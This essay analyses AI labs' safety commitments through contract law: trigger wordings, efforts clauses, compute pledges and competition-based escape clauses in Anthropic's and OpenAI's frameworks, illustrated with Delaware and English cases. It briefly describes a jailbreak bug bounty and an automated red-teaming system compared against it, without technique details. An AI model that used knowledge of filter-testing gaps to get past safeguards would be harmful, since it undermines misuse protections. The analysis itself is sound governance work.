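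The phrase "if we have reason to believe" makes the duty depend on the evidence the lab has, whether or not anyone drew the conclusion. The Restatement's comments define a similar phrase, "reason to know", to cover cases where an ordinary person would infer the fact and cases where the chance is substantial enough that a careful person would act as though it might be true. A challenger still has to find the evidence, but doesn't have to prove what anyone at the lab believed.

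Under the wording "unless we can show otherwise," the safeguards apply by default. To avoid them, the lab has to produce an argument that the model falls short of the threshold, and missing tests count against the lab.

If a lab defines the danger threshold as a specific test score, it can check the score to decide whether the threshold has been reached, which removes most of the doubt. The remaining errors come from the test, which may be out of date or badly run.

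The earlier example of a hundred launches gives a rough way to choose. Suppose that a missed danger is *w* times as bad as a needless safeguard, and that a committee puts the chance that a model is dangerous at *p*. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of *p* × *w*, and adding them has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so adding them is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*w* + 1). The lab should therefore act once the chance exceeds about 9% if a missed danger is 10 times as bad, or about 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

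When a committee says it has "concluded" that a model is dangerous, it normally means that it thinks danger is more likely than not. That is a cut-off of 50%, which is correct only when *w* is 1, meaning that a missed catastrophe is no worse than a needless delay. A committee that thinks there is a 30% chance of danger can honestly say it has not concluded that the model is dangerous, but it should still add the safeguards.

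The wordings give different answers in the two real disputes:

| Wording | Anthropic's pace condition, 15 July 2026 | Long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| "If we conclude" | Not triggered, because Anthropic had not concluded it | Not triggered, because OpenAI thought the ability was absent |
| "If we have reason to believe" | Probably triggered, since its own figures implied 1.97 | Arguable, given the older model's results |
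| "Unless we can show otherwise" | Triggered, unless Anthropic could rule out a doubling | Probably triggered, since OpenAI had only substitute tests |
| A named test result | Not triggered at 1.97 if the mark is 2 | Unusable, because no accepted test existed |

Anthropic has used more than one of these wordings. Its 2023 policy relied on tests named in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a duty to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms. Under that duty, doubt counted against the company. The current threshold for automated research is met only "if we determine" that it is, so the public again bears much of the risk when the evidence is unclear. Part of the definition is still cautious, because automation only has to be a "plausible" cause of the doubling. But the further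 acceleration has to be "likely", so doubt on that point counts against finding the threshold met.

The main objection to "unless we can show otherwise" is that nobody can prove a model is below a danger threshold. As models improve, they reach the maximum score on the available tests, and a lab may soon be unable to rule out any threshold. Every new model, even a harmless one, would then trigger every safeguard, and the lab would be tempted to lower its standard of evidence. Anthropic already finds it difficult to rule out that a model has reached its research threshold without relying on subjective judgements.

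OpenAI's experience suggests that the approach can work for now. The company used two sets of tests to rule out its High level in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, and accepted that it couldn't rule out High in cybersecurity. But its framework doesn't require this caution. It says only that threshold decisions reflect test results and "holistic judgment", so OpenAI could go back to waiting for definite evidence without changing the framework.

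The burden can also depend on how demanding the response is. OpenAI's framework has a mild version of this, in which the company promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. Closer monitoring demands little enough that a lab can begin it on a modest suspicion. Halting development demands far more, and a lab that had to halt whenever it could not rule out a danger would probably spend its effort on arguing that it could rule the danger out.

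## Promises to try

When a model meets a trigger, the lab has to respond, but often it has promised only to try. Lawyers call this an efforts clause. A lab can fail without breaking such a promise, so an outsider who sees dangerous requests getting through still has to find out how hard the lab tried to stop them.

### Best, reasonable and commercially reasonable

Lawyers who negotiate company sales often rank the usual phrases for a promise to try by how much effort each requires. They put "best efforts" at the top, "reasonable efforts" below it, and "commercially reasonable efforts", which sounds the most protective of the company's profits, near the bottom.

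American courts often refuse to rank "best efforts" above "reasonable efforts". If "best efforts" meant every possible effort, a company might have to ruin itself over a minor promise, so judges limit the phrase to what is reasonable. That leaves little difference between the two. Contracts seldom state how much more time or money "best efforts" requires, so a judge who wanted to separate the phrases would have to invent the difference. Delaware's courts still treat an efforts clause as creating affirmative duties, but they work out from the context what those duties are, according to *Chancery Declines to Dismiss Claim*, a case summary by the law firm Morris James. English judges are more willing to rank the phrases, and tend to expect more from a party that promised its "best endeavours" than from one that promised "reasonable endeavours".

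Delaware's Supreme Court considered two levels of promised effort in *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017). Energy Transfer had agreed to buy Williams, another pipeline company, and regretted it when the energy market fell. The merger depended on Energy Transfer's own tax lawyers giving an opinion that part of the deal would be tax-free. The lawyers decided they couldn't, and Energy Transfer withdrew. It had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to secure the tax treatment and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. The Supreme Court held that these promises required it to take all reasonable steps, as Glasscock noted in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2024).

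The trial judge had looked for something Energy Transfer did to obstruct the opinion and found nothing. The Supreme Court thought this was too narrow, because a company that has promised to try can break its promise by doing nothing. Once the other side proves such a breach, the company has to show that its inaction made no material difference. Williams lost anyway, because the majority concluded that the lawyers would have refused to give the opinion whatever Energy Transfer did.

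A lab that promised any kind of effort to block dangerous help therefore could not defend itself merely by saying that it had not weakened the filter.

### How much profit to give up

Trying usually costs money, and a company can always say that it stopped when the cost became unreasonable. A federal appeals court considered that defence in *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979). Falstaff, a brewer, had bought the Ballantine beer brand for $4 million plus 50 cents for every barrel sold over six years, and had promised to use its best efforts to maintain a high volume of sales. In 1975 a new owner took control of Falstaff, which was losing money, and cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed four of its six distribution centres. Falstaff recovered, but Ballantine's sales collapsed.

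Judge Friendly accepted that Falstaff could consider its own interests and didn't have to spend itself into bankruptcy. But it could not put profit above everything else without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. The sellers didn't have to identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. They only had to show that it didn't care about sales volume. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

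England's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012). Under a 15-year agreement, the airport had promised its best endeavours to promote the services of Jet2, a low-cost airline. For four years it paid staff to keep the airport open early in the morning and late at night for Jet2's flights. Then the airport, which was losing money, gave Jet2 a week's notice that it would stop. Two of the three judges held that it had to stay open at those hours at its own expense, because a low-cost airline needs them to get enough use out of its aircraft. They did not decide what would happen if Jet2 could never run the route at a profit. The third judge thought the promise too vague to enforce, since the parties had said nothing about opening hours.

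For a lab, much of the cost of trying comes from delay. If a lab promised its best efforts to keep its models from helping with biological weapons, these cases suggest that it couldn't give up just because another month of work would reduce its revenue. They don't establish how many months of delay it would have to accept.

Friendly's way of allocating the burden of proof is especially useful for checking a lab. An outside reviewer probably can't tell which filter the lab should have built, but may find messages showing that nobody in charge cared whether the lab's filter worked. The lab would then have to show that nothing it could afford would have helped.

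### Johnson & Johnson's two robots

Many recent disputes about effort concern earnouts, the later payments a buyer owes if the business it bought reaches agreed targets. The $50 million in the earlier drug example is an earnout. The buyer controls the work and avoids the payment if the work fails, so careful sellers ask for a benchmark for the buyer's effort. An inward-facing clause compares that effort with what the buyer puts into its own similar projects, while an outward-facing clause compares it with what similar companies do.

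In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Auris feared that its main robot, iPlatform, would have to compete with Verb, a robot that Johnson & Johnson was already developing. The contract therefore required Johnson & Johnson to make efforts consistent with its "usual practice" for its "priority medical device products" with similar potential at a similar stage. Only Velys, a robot for orthopaedic surgery, fitted this description.

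LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, describes how differently Johnson & Johnson treated Velys and iPlatform. The Velys team had tight deadlines, cash bonuses for quick approvals and a plan to get a simple version approved first. Within days of buying Auris, Johnson & Johnson put iPlatform into a contest with Verb. More than 80 Auris staff stopped their planned work to prepare an early prototype for seven operations, all much more complex than those Auris had planned for the first milestone. iPlatform won, and Johnson & Johnson then decided to combine it with Verb, moving over 200 Verb employees onto the project. The company forecast internally that this would cause a one-year delay. It later removed bonuses for the original milestones and told Auris staff that the milestones were "canceled".

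Johnson & Johnson relied on ten factors that the contract let it consider, including safety, competition and expected profit. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the factors let the company choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but not abandon the milestones for other business goals. That freedom to choose still protected the company in the case of another Auris robot. It spent months trying to persuade regulators that the robot didn't need a new clinical trial, failed, and missed the deadline. The trial judge called its efforts flawed but found no breach, because success would have saved time.

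The company also argued that it had spent $2.25 billion on the programme. The courts gave this little weight because much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects, and they were judging how the company used its resources to reach the milestones. A lab could make the same argument by announcing a large safety budget that includes work it would have done for its products anyway.

The contract also barred Johnson & Johnson from taking the cost of an earnout payment into account when making decisions. The company's chief financial officer had told the chief executive that the combined robot's valuation looked better "when you consider what will also happen with" the contingent payment. The trial judge treated the approval that followed as a breach of this term as well.

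In September 2024 the trial court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion, part of it for fraud over a separate milestone. The Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in January 2026 but removed the damages for iPlatform's first milestone. Those damages were about $300 million, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein. The contract had tied the milestone payment to one type of regulatory approval, which the regulator had stopped offering for robots like iPlatform. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to the sellers' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026).

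### Finding a similar company

The sellers in *Himawan* had an outward-facing clause but lost their case. Cephalon bought their company, Ception, in 2010 for $250 million, and agreed to pay up to $400 million more depending on whether one drug won approval for two diseases, a form of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon had "complete discretion" over the business, but had to make the efforts that "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" would make. The asthma treatment succeeded, and the sellers received $200 million. Cephalon gave up on the oesophageal disease after a failed trial and a series of proposals that regulators rejected.

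Before the trial, Glasscock had suggested comparing Cephalon with real drug companies, but after hearing the evidence he found this "unworkable". The sellers pointed to Sanofi and Regeneron, which had persisted after mixed early results and developed a treatment for the same disease. The buyers replied that those companies had much larger budgets and a different kind of drug, and named other companies that had given up. No real company had faced the same conditions, so Glasscock asked what a reasonable company in the buyers' position would have done in its own interest. He concluded that such a company could have stopped development. In *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision for the reasons he gave.

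On Glasscock's reading, the buyer could even count the milestone payments among the costs that made the drug unattractive. Johnson & Johnson's contract, by contrast, forbade this. The sellers complained that Glasscock's reading protected them only when the buyer acted against its own interests. He answered that they could have bargained for more protection.

That reading would suit safety work poorly. Stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mostly benefits people who never pay the lab, so a lab acting in its own interest might reasonably do little of it. A lab that promises "commercially reasonable" safety efforts should at least specify that losing revenue from a delayed launch is not a reason to do less.

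The sellers won in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2024), although their clause was also outward-facing, according to *Earnouts* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. Alexion had bought the drug developer Syntimmune in 2018, paying $400 million upfront and promising up to $800 million more tied to eight milestones. The law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts that Alexion paused a clinical trial of Syntimmune's drug. Alexion's own staff and a consultant concluded there was enough evidence to continue, but the company didn't resume the trial. It cut its internal estimates of the drug's chances in two diseases from 30% and 34% to 10% each, and ended the programme in December 2021.

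The court held that ending the programme broke the promise and that Alexion also owed $130 million for a milestone the drug had already reached (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Pharma Buyer Failed*). In June 2025 the court awarded more than $180 million for the breach. It based the calculation on probabilities, so a $100 million milestone with a 30% chance of success, for example, would be worth $30 million (Cleary Gottlieb, *Calculating Pharma Earnout Damages*). In August 2026 the court was still settling how to calculate interest for the final judgment (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*). An appeal normally has to wait for that judgment.

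In both cases the most useful evidence came from inside the company, even though the clause judged the company's efforts against those of other companies. An adviser to Cephalon's new owner had judged the drug unpromising for the second disease, while Alexion's consultant had thought its drug worth continuing. An outward-facing clause would be hard to use against a lab if reviewers could see only what its rivals had published.

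### "Significant effort" and a dated goal

Anthropic promises in its policy to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and into sharing what it finds. It also promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and costs no more to adopt. Neither promise has a benchmark for the effort. Anthropic runs many tests and probably keeps the promise to investigate, but it could run far fewer and still call the effort significant.

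One of its non-binding roadmap goals was much easier to check. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, which has had hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would match or exceed their collective ability to get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. A report would assess whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

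Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

This is a strong result, but it doesn't quite match the goal. The goal included chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison covered only filters for biological weapons. It is also easier to beat the best single submission on each question than to beat everything the participants found together, since ten people may find ten different weaknesses. Anthropic ran the bounties, chose the comparison and judged the outcome, and has promised a fuller account. Still, outsiders can raise these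 objections only because Anthropic said in advance what it would compare.

Another goal had no comparator. Anthropic had said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are safe, meaning that it would try hard to prove itself wrong. When it retired that goal in October, it admitted that it had not done this as extensively as it had intended. It deserves credit for the admission, but without a comparator, nobody outside the company can tell how far short it fell.

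Dates also help reveal priorities. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use the resources for a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to make a bigger difference. Readers can disagree with that choice, but without a date they might never have known about it.

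### Twenty per cent of what?

A lab can also promise a fixed amount of a resource. Courts rarely add such a figure to a contract that lacks one. LeGrow cites an earlier Delaware case, *Squid Soap*, in which a seller argued that the buyer should have spent at least $1 million on marketing. The judge refused to read that minimum into the contract because the parties could easily have written it down.

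In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI didn't explain whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not received, or which research would count toward the 20%. It was also unclear how to spread the 20% over four years. As an invented example, if the computing power a lab had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the lab's total capacity then tripled every year, the lab would do 4,000 units of work over four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700).

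| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the lab uses | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of its July 2023 capacity, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of one year's July 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading of the pledge, though a casual reader could easily have understood it that way. The other two readings differ by a factor of four, and under both, the team's share of the lab's computing shrinks as the lab grows.

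Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it had never received anything close to 20%. The sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the figure. Without the company's usage records, outsiders can't determine how much the team received, or how much it should have received by then.

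The four years run until the summer of 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. Alexion tried a similar argument in an earlier round of its case, saying that complaints about the first two years were premature because it had seven years to reach its milestones. *Earnouts* (2021), another DealLawyers.com post, reports that the court expected persistent effort. A lab that promises a share of its computing should therefore say how much it will provide each quarter and keep records that a reviewer can compare with the promise. Those records would show how much computing the team received, but not whether the lab had given it good people and useful projects.

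### Three clauses for the same work

In the invented commitment, the lab promised "best efforts" to block help with biological weapons before releasing a model. It could have written that promise in at least three ways:

A bare promise would read, "We will use best efforts to block that help." An inward-facing one would read, "We will give this work at least the staff, computing power and senior attention that we usually give a priority product at a similar stage." An outward-facing one would read, "We will give this work at least the effort that developers of comparable models typically give it."

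Suppose the lab assigns two engineers to the filter for a month, which is two engineer-months of work. The lab's last priority product took 200 engineer-months. Three rivals spent three, four and six engineer-months on similar filters.

| Clause | What a reviewer compares | Likely finding | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The work done with what seems reasonable | Open to argument, unless messages show that nobody cared | Record a few plausible steps |
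| Inward-facing | The filter with the lab's own priority products | A large gap that the lab has to explain | Count product work as safety work |
| Outward-facing | The filter with rivals' filters | Somewhat low, but arguable | Choose less careful rivals as comparable |

The inward-facing clause is the most demanding here. A filter may be a smaller job than a product, so the lab wouldn't necessarily have to spend 200 engineer-months on it. But a reviewer could also check whether the filter team waited longer for computing power, lost staff to other projects, or had bonuses tied to the launch date. A decision like Anthropic's in November to move more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work would count in a lab's favour.

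This clause is also harder to weaken over time, because a lab could lower the standard only by neglecting its own most important products. The word "priority" matters because, if the clause referred only to the lab's usual practice for safety work, a lab that had always neglected safety could go on neglecting it.

An inward-facing clause is less useful for a lab that does everything badly. A small developer with rushed products and poor security could do its safety work just as badly and still comply. An outward-facing clause would hold it to the standards of more careful companies, if there are any.

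### When every lab does a little less

A standard that compares a lab's effort with other labs' gets weaker if the whole industry cuts back. Suppose five labs each put 40 engineer-months into misuse filters for every new model, and each thinks 90% of the typical amount is close enough. For the next model they all spend 36. That becomes the typical amount, so they spend a little over 32 on the one after. After five rounds they spend about 24 each, a fall of roughly 41%, though no lab has done noticeably less than its rivals. This can happen without the labs agreeing to it or even wanting it, as long as each one keeps doing slightly less than the others did last time.

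Courts don't always accept an industry's habits as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather forecasts that would have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

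Hand was deciding what the owners ought to have provided, so he could find the industry's custom inadequate. A clause that refers to what developers "typically" do makes the industry's custom the standard. The lab could instead promise the effort "that a careful developer would use, whether or not others do". A reviewer could then criticise the whole industry, but would again have to decide what care requires, with less help from comparisons with other developers.

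The lab could also set a floor, such as never spending less than it did in 2026. That would stop the slide in the example, but a floor measured in engineer-months would soon mean little if AI agents took over much of the engineering.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal avoided this problem by comparing the lab's testing with what attackers find. If people who look for jailbreaks get better tools, a lab has to improve its own testing to keep up, even if every other lab is doing less. But the lab usually also runs the bounty for finding jailbreaks, and it could make the comparison easier by offering smaller rewards, which would attract weaker attackers.

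## Exceptions for competition and other emergencies

An escape clause suspends or lowers a commitment in stated circumstances. It can weaken a promise in a day, whereas a promise measured against rivals' effort weakens gradually as they cut back. Escape clauses in ordinary contracts cover wars, storms and collapsing businesses, but those in the labs' frameworks usually cover competition from another lab.

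### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's clause concerns "marginal risk", the risk its model adds to what other models already pose. Before OpenAI can lower its safeguards, it has to take four steps:

1. It must "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system at OpenAI's High or Critical level, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to.
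2. It must conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must stay more protective than the rival and "share information to validate this claim".

OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival only in the area where the rival's are weak, so a rival's weak protection against cyberattacks wouldn't justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

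The first step is strict for an escape clause, because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards while it is unsure about the rival. But the clause doesn't specify what evidence would count. OpenAI can attack a released model's filters and measure how often the attacks succeed. It can do much less with a model that a rival has developed but not released, which the clause also covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, mentions only releases and leaves out the duty to share validating information.

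OpenAI's framework doesn't specify the safeguards for the Critical level, so readers can't tell whether a rival's safeguards are comparable or how far OpenAI has lowered its own. It also sets no deadline for the acknowledgement and no date for restoring the safeguards, even if the rival fixes its model.

Another passage may let OpenAI avoid these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of rivals' safeguards. The group could accept weaker safeguards because a careless rival had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI may have meant only that the group should know what else is available to attackers. It could remove the ambiguity by requiring any reduction in safeguards based on a rival's conduct to go through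 the adjustment clause.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August but does not appear to have replaced the clause. It wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, but gave no new text. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer training practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still rates models by the High and Critical levels.

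Even if OpenAI used the clause, its other commitments might still apply. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That commitment has no exception for competition, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic uses its rivals' conduct the other way round. Having dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals do, it lists three situations in which their conduct would create a duty:

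| Scenario | Evidence that starts the duty | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and as much delay as that takes |
| Rivals have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
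| A rival has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |

Anthropic judges the evidence in all three scenarios, and no outsider has to confirm its conclusion. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

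The two scenarios that can require a delay leave out a very likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safety. If those chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of getting strong evidence about all five, even if all five are careful. Amodei describes the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, and while that remains true, a clear lead is also unlikely.

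A lead would be hard to establish because the labs measure progress differently. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, but not Critical, for AI self-improvement, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That rating doesn't show whether Astra would meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable", which depends on a different threshold.

The duty in the first scenario is also easier to end than to start. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before it has to delay, but the duty ends once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rumour about a competitor's next model could change that belief.

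Both labs ask for strong evidence, but OpenAI has to keep its safeguards when it is unsure about a rival, whereas Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay when it is unsure. The second scenario would become more useful if rivals published their safety arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI published a convincing one, Anthropic would find it harder to say that it lacked evidence.

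Anthropic can also cite its rivals as a reason to carry on. If it finds that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, but justifies carrying on partly because others pose a risk anyway, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need explicit approval for the report from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. OpenAI's adjustment clause doesn't require this extra approval, but Anthropic doesn't explain who decides whether the comparison played a major role.

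### The case for watching rivals

The argument for these clauses is that the public faces the combined risk from every lab, so a lab that considers only the risk from its own models may increase the total. This is a collective action problem, in which each lab's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose two labs split a market of 100 million users. The careful lab's model is involved in one serious misuse per million users, and the careless lab's model in five. The careful lab's strict filters annoy customers, so it has only 30 million users. The total is then 380 incidents (30 × 1 + 70 × 5). If the careful lab relaxed its filters slightly, it might win back 20 million users while its rate rose to two per million. The total would fall to 350 (50 × 2 + 50 × 5), even though incidents involving the careful lab's model would rise from 30 to 100.

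The argument fails if the careful lab's rate rises above 2.6 per million. At three per million, the total would be 400, which is worse than before. If the strict filters had driven away only 5 million users instead of 20 million, the break-even rate would be 1.4. A lab that relies on this argument therefore needs evidence about how many users would switch, and its sales team has an incentive to give a high estimate.

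The argument that a lab reduces harm by winning customers from a careless rival is weakest for the worst kinds of misuse. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model, however popular the others are, so winning ordinary customers does nothing to stop that person. The lab can then argue only that its weaker filter adds little to an existing danger. But if ten relaxations each raise the overall risk by 2%, the total rises by about 22%, even though each lab could fairly say that its own change was not meaningful.

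Neither lab thinks it can solve this problem alone. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures. Until then, each lab judges its own rivals and can always find one that is less careful in some respect.

### What Fresenius had to prove

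Courts are skeptical when a party to a contract claims an emergency just as its promise becomes burdensome. In company sales, for example, months can pass between signing and completion, so the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", roughly a severe and lasting loss of value. Delaware's courts require the buyer to prove that effect unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

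*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) was the first case in which a Delaware court let a buyer withdraw on this ground. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, had agreed in April 2017 to pay about $4.3 billion for Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. In each of the next four quarters, Akorn's revenue was more than 25% lower than a year earlier. Anonymous letters also alleged serious faults in its product development. Fresenius used its contractual right to inspect Akorn and sent lawyers and technical consultants, who found widespread failures in how Akorn protected its laboratory data.

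Vice Chancellor Laster held a five-day trial, with 54 depositions and nearly 1,900 exhibits. Akorn blamed a downturn in the generics industry, a risk the contract mostly left with the buyer. Laster compared Akorn with similar companies and found it had done much worse, largely because new competitors had entered the markets for its main products. The decline had already lasted a year and showed no sign of ending. He estimated that the regulatory problems alone would cost about $900 million, or 21% of the agreed value of Akorn's shares.

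He also found that Fresenius had spent about a week pursuing a slower route to antitrust approval than it had promised, but he considered this breach too minor to matter. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2018.

A lab that cites a rival can rarely produce evidence this good, because it has no right to inspect the rival's files. It can still run the same attacks on both companies' released models, publish the results and ask the rival to explain them. The questions in *Akorn* also apply here. A weakness in the rival's model isn't a lasting change if the rival will fix it within days, and it doesn't justify doing less if every lab has it, including the one complaining.

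### Causing the emergency, or failing to limit it

A party that breaks a promise usually can't benefit from the consequences. Under the prevention doctrine, it can't rely on the failure of a condition if its own breach materially contributed to that failure.

In March 2020, the investment firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, which sells cake decorations to supermarkets, for $550 million. The pandemic cut DecoPac's sales, and Kohlberg wanted to withdraw. The sellers could force it to complete the purchase only if its loans came through, and they hadn't. In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick found that Kohlberg had not made the effort it had promised to obtain the loans, so it couldn't use the missing loans as an excuse. She ordered it to buy the company. She also rejected its claim of a material adverse effect, since DecoPac's sales had largely recovered.

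A lab could help cause the emergency it cites. If it broke a promise to protect its model weights and a careless rival stole and released them, the doctrine would be a natural objection to the lab using that release as an excuse. But the doctrine normally requires a breach, and a lab that launches early and pushes its rivals into rushing may not have broken any promise. A framework would therefore need to state separately that a lab can't rely on a danger it provoked.

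Force majeure clauses deal with events outside a party's control, such as storms, wars and sanctions. They typically require the affected party to give prompt notice, do what it reasonably can to limit the effects, and resume its duties when the event ends. The event must also be the real cause of the failure. In *Point Energy Partners Permian v. MRC Permian* (2023), an oil company had to start drilling a new well by 21 May 2017 to keep part of a lease. It recorded the wrong deadline and scheduled the work for June, then cited force majeure because trouble at a well elsewhere had delayed its rig by about 30 hours. The Texas Supreme Court held that the clause didn't cover drilling the company had already scheduled for after the deadline. Similarly, a lab whose filter was already months behind schedule shouldn't be able to blame a rival's launch last week for the delay.

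The duty to limit the effects may be narrower than an outsider would expect. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), a shipowner suspended its services after American sanctions on its customer's parent company threatened to delay payments in dollars. The customer offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of converting them. The contract didn't excuse the shipowner for problems it could overcome with reasonable endeavours, but the UK Supreme Court held that this didn't oblige it to accept a currency the contract hadn't specified. A safety framework should therefore name the alternatives a lab must try before it lowers a safeguard. One could be to offer the model only to vetted users, which OpenAI already lists as a possible safeguard.

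### Four tests for an exception

These cases suggest four requirements for an escape clause in a safety framework. The lab should name in advance the evidence it will rely on, such as the results of the same attacks on both models, run by an outside evaluator. It should give notice before it lowers a safeguard, or within a few days afterward if it can't wait. The departure should be as small as possible, limited to the safeguard that the rival's conduct has made less useful. The departure should also expire automatically unless the lab proves its case again.

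| Test | OpenAI's adjustment clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Named evidence | A high standard, but no named tests or sources | "Clear" or "strong" evidence, with no named tests or sources |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | No duty to announce that a scenario has started or ended |
| Smallest departure | Must stay above the rival, but could drop to just above it | The first scenario's duty to delay ends completely when Anthropic stops believing in its lead |
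| Automatic expiry | None | No date for checking again whether a duty applies |

The tests need some adjustment for Anthropic, because its scenarios create duties instead of suspending them. The risk is that Anthropic never finds that a scenario applies. It could promise to state in every Risk Report whether it thinks each scenario applies, with its evidence about each competitor. It now has to publish a comparison with competitors only if it uses their risk to justify its own.

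Public notice that a rival's filter is weak helps attackers choose a target. A lab could warn the rival and the relevant authorities privately first, and publish the details after the rival has had time to repair the filter. An evaluator could confirm the date of the private warning, so that the lab couldn't make up the date later.

### Two labs that cite each other

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have adopted OpenAI's clause. In February, each lab's filter misses 2% of test attacks and each lab reviews suspicious accounts within an hour, as promised.

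| Month | Alder's filter misses | Alder reviews accounts within | Birch's filter misses | Birch reviews accounts within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2% | 1 hour | 2% | 1 hour |
| March | 6% | 1 hour | 2% | 24 hours |
| April | 6% | 1 hour | 2% | 48 hours |
| May | 10% | 1 hour | 2% | 48 hours |

In March, Birch's reviewers fall behind and start taking a day to catch abusers. Alder confirms this, announces an adjustment and loosens the filter that its customers have complained about. It argues that it is still more protective than Birch because it catches abusers 24 times sooner. In April, Birch points out that Alder's filter misses three times as many attacks as its own, and extends its reviewers' time limit to 48 hours. In May, Alder cites the longer delay and loosens its filter again.

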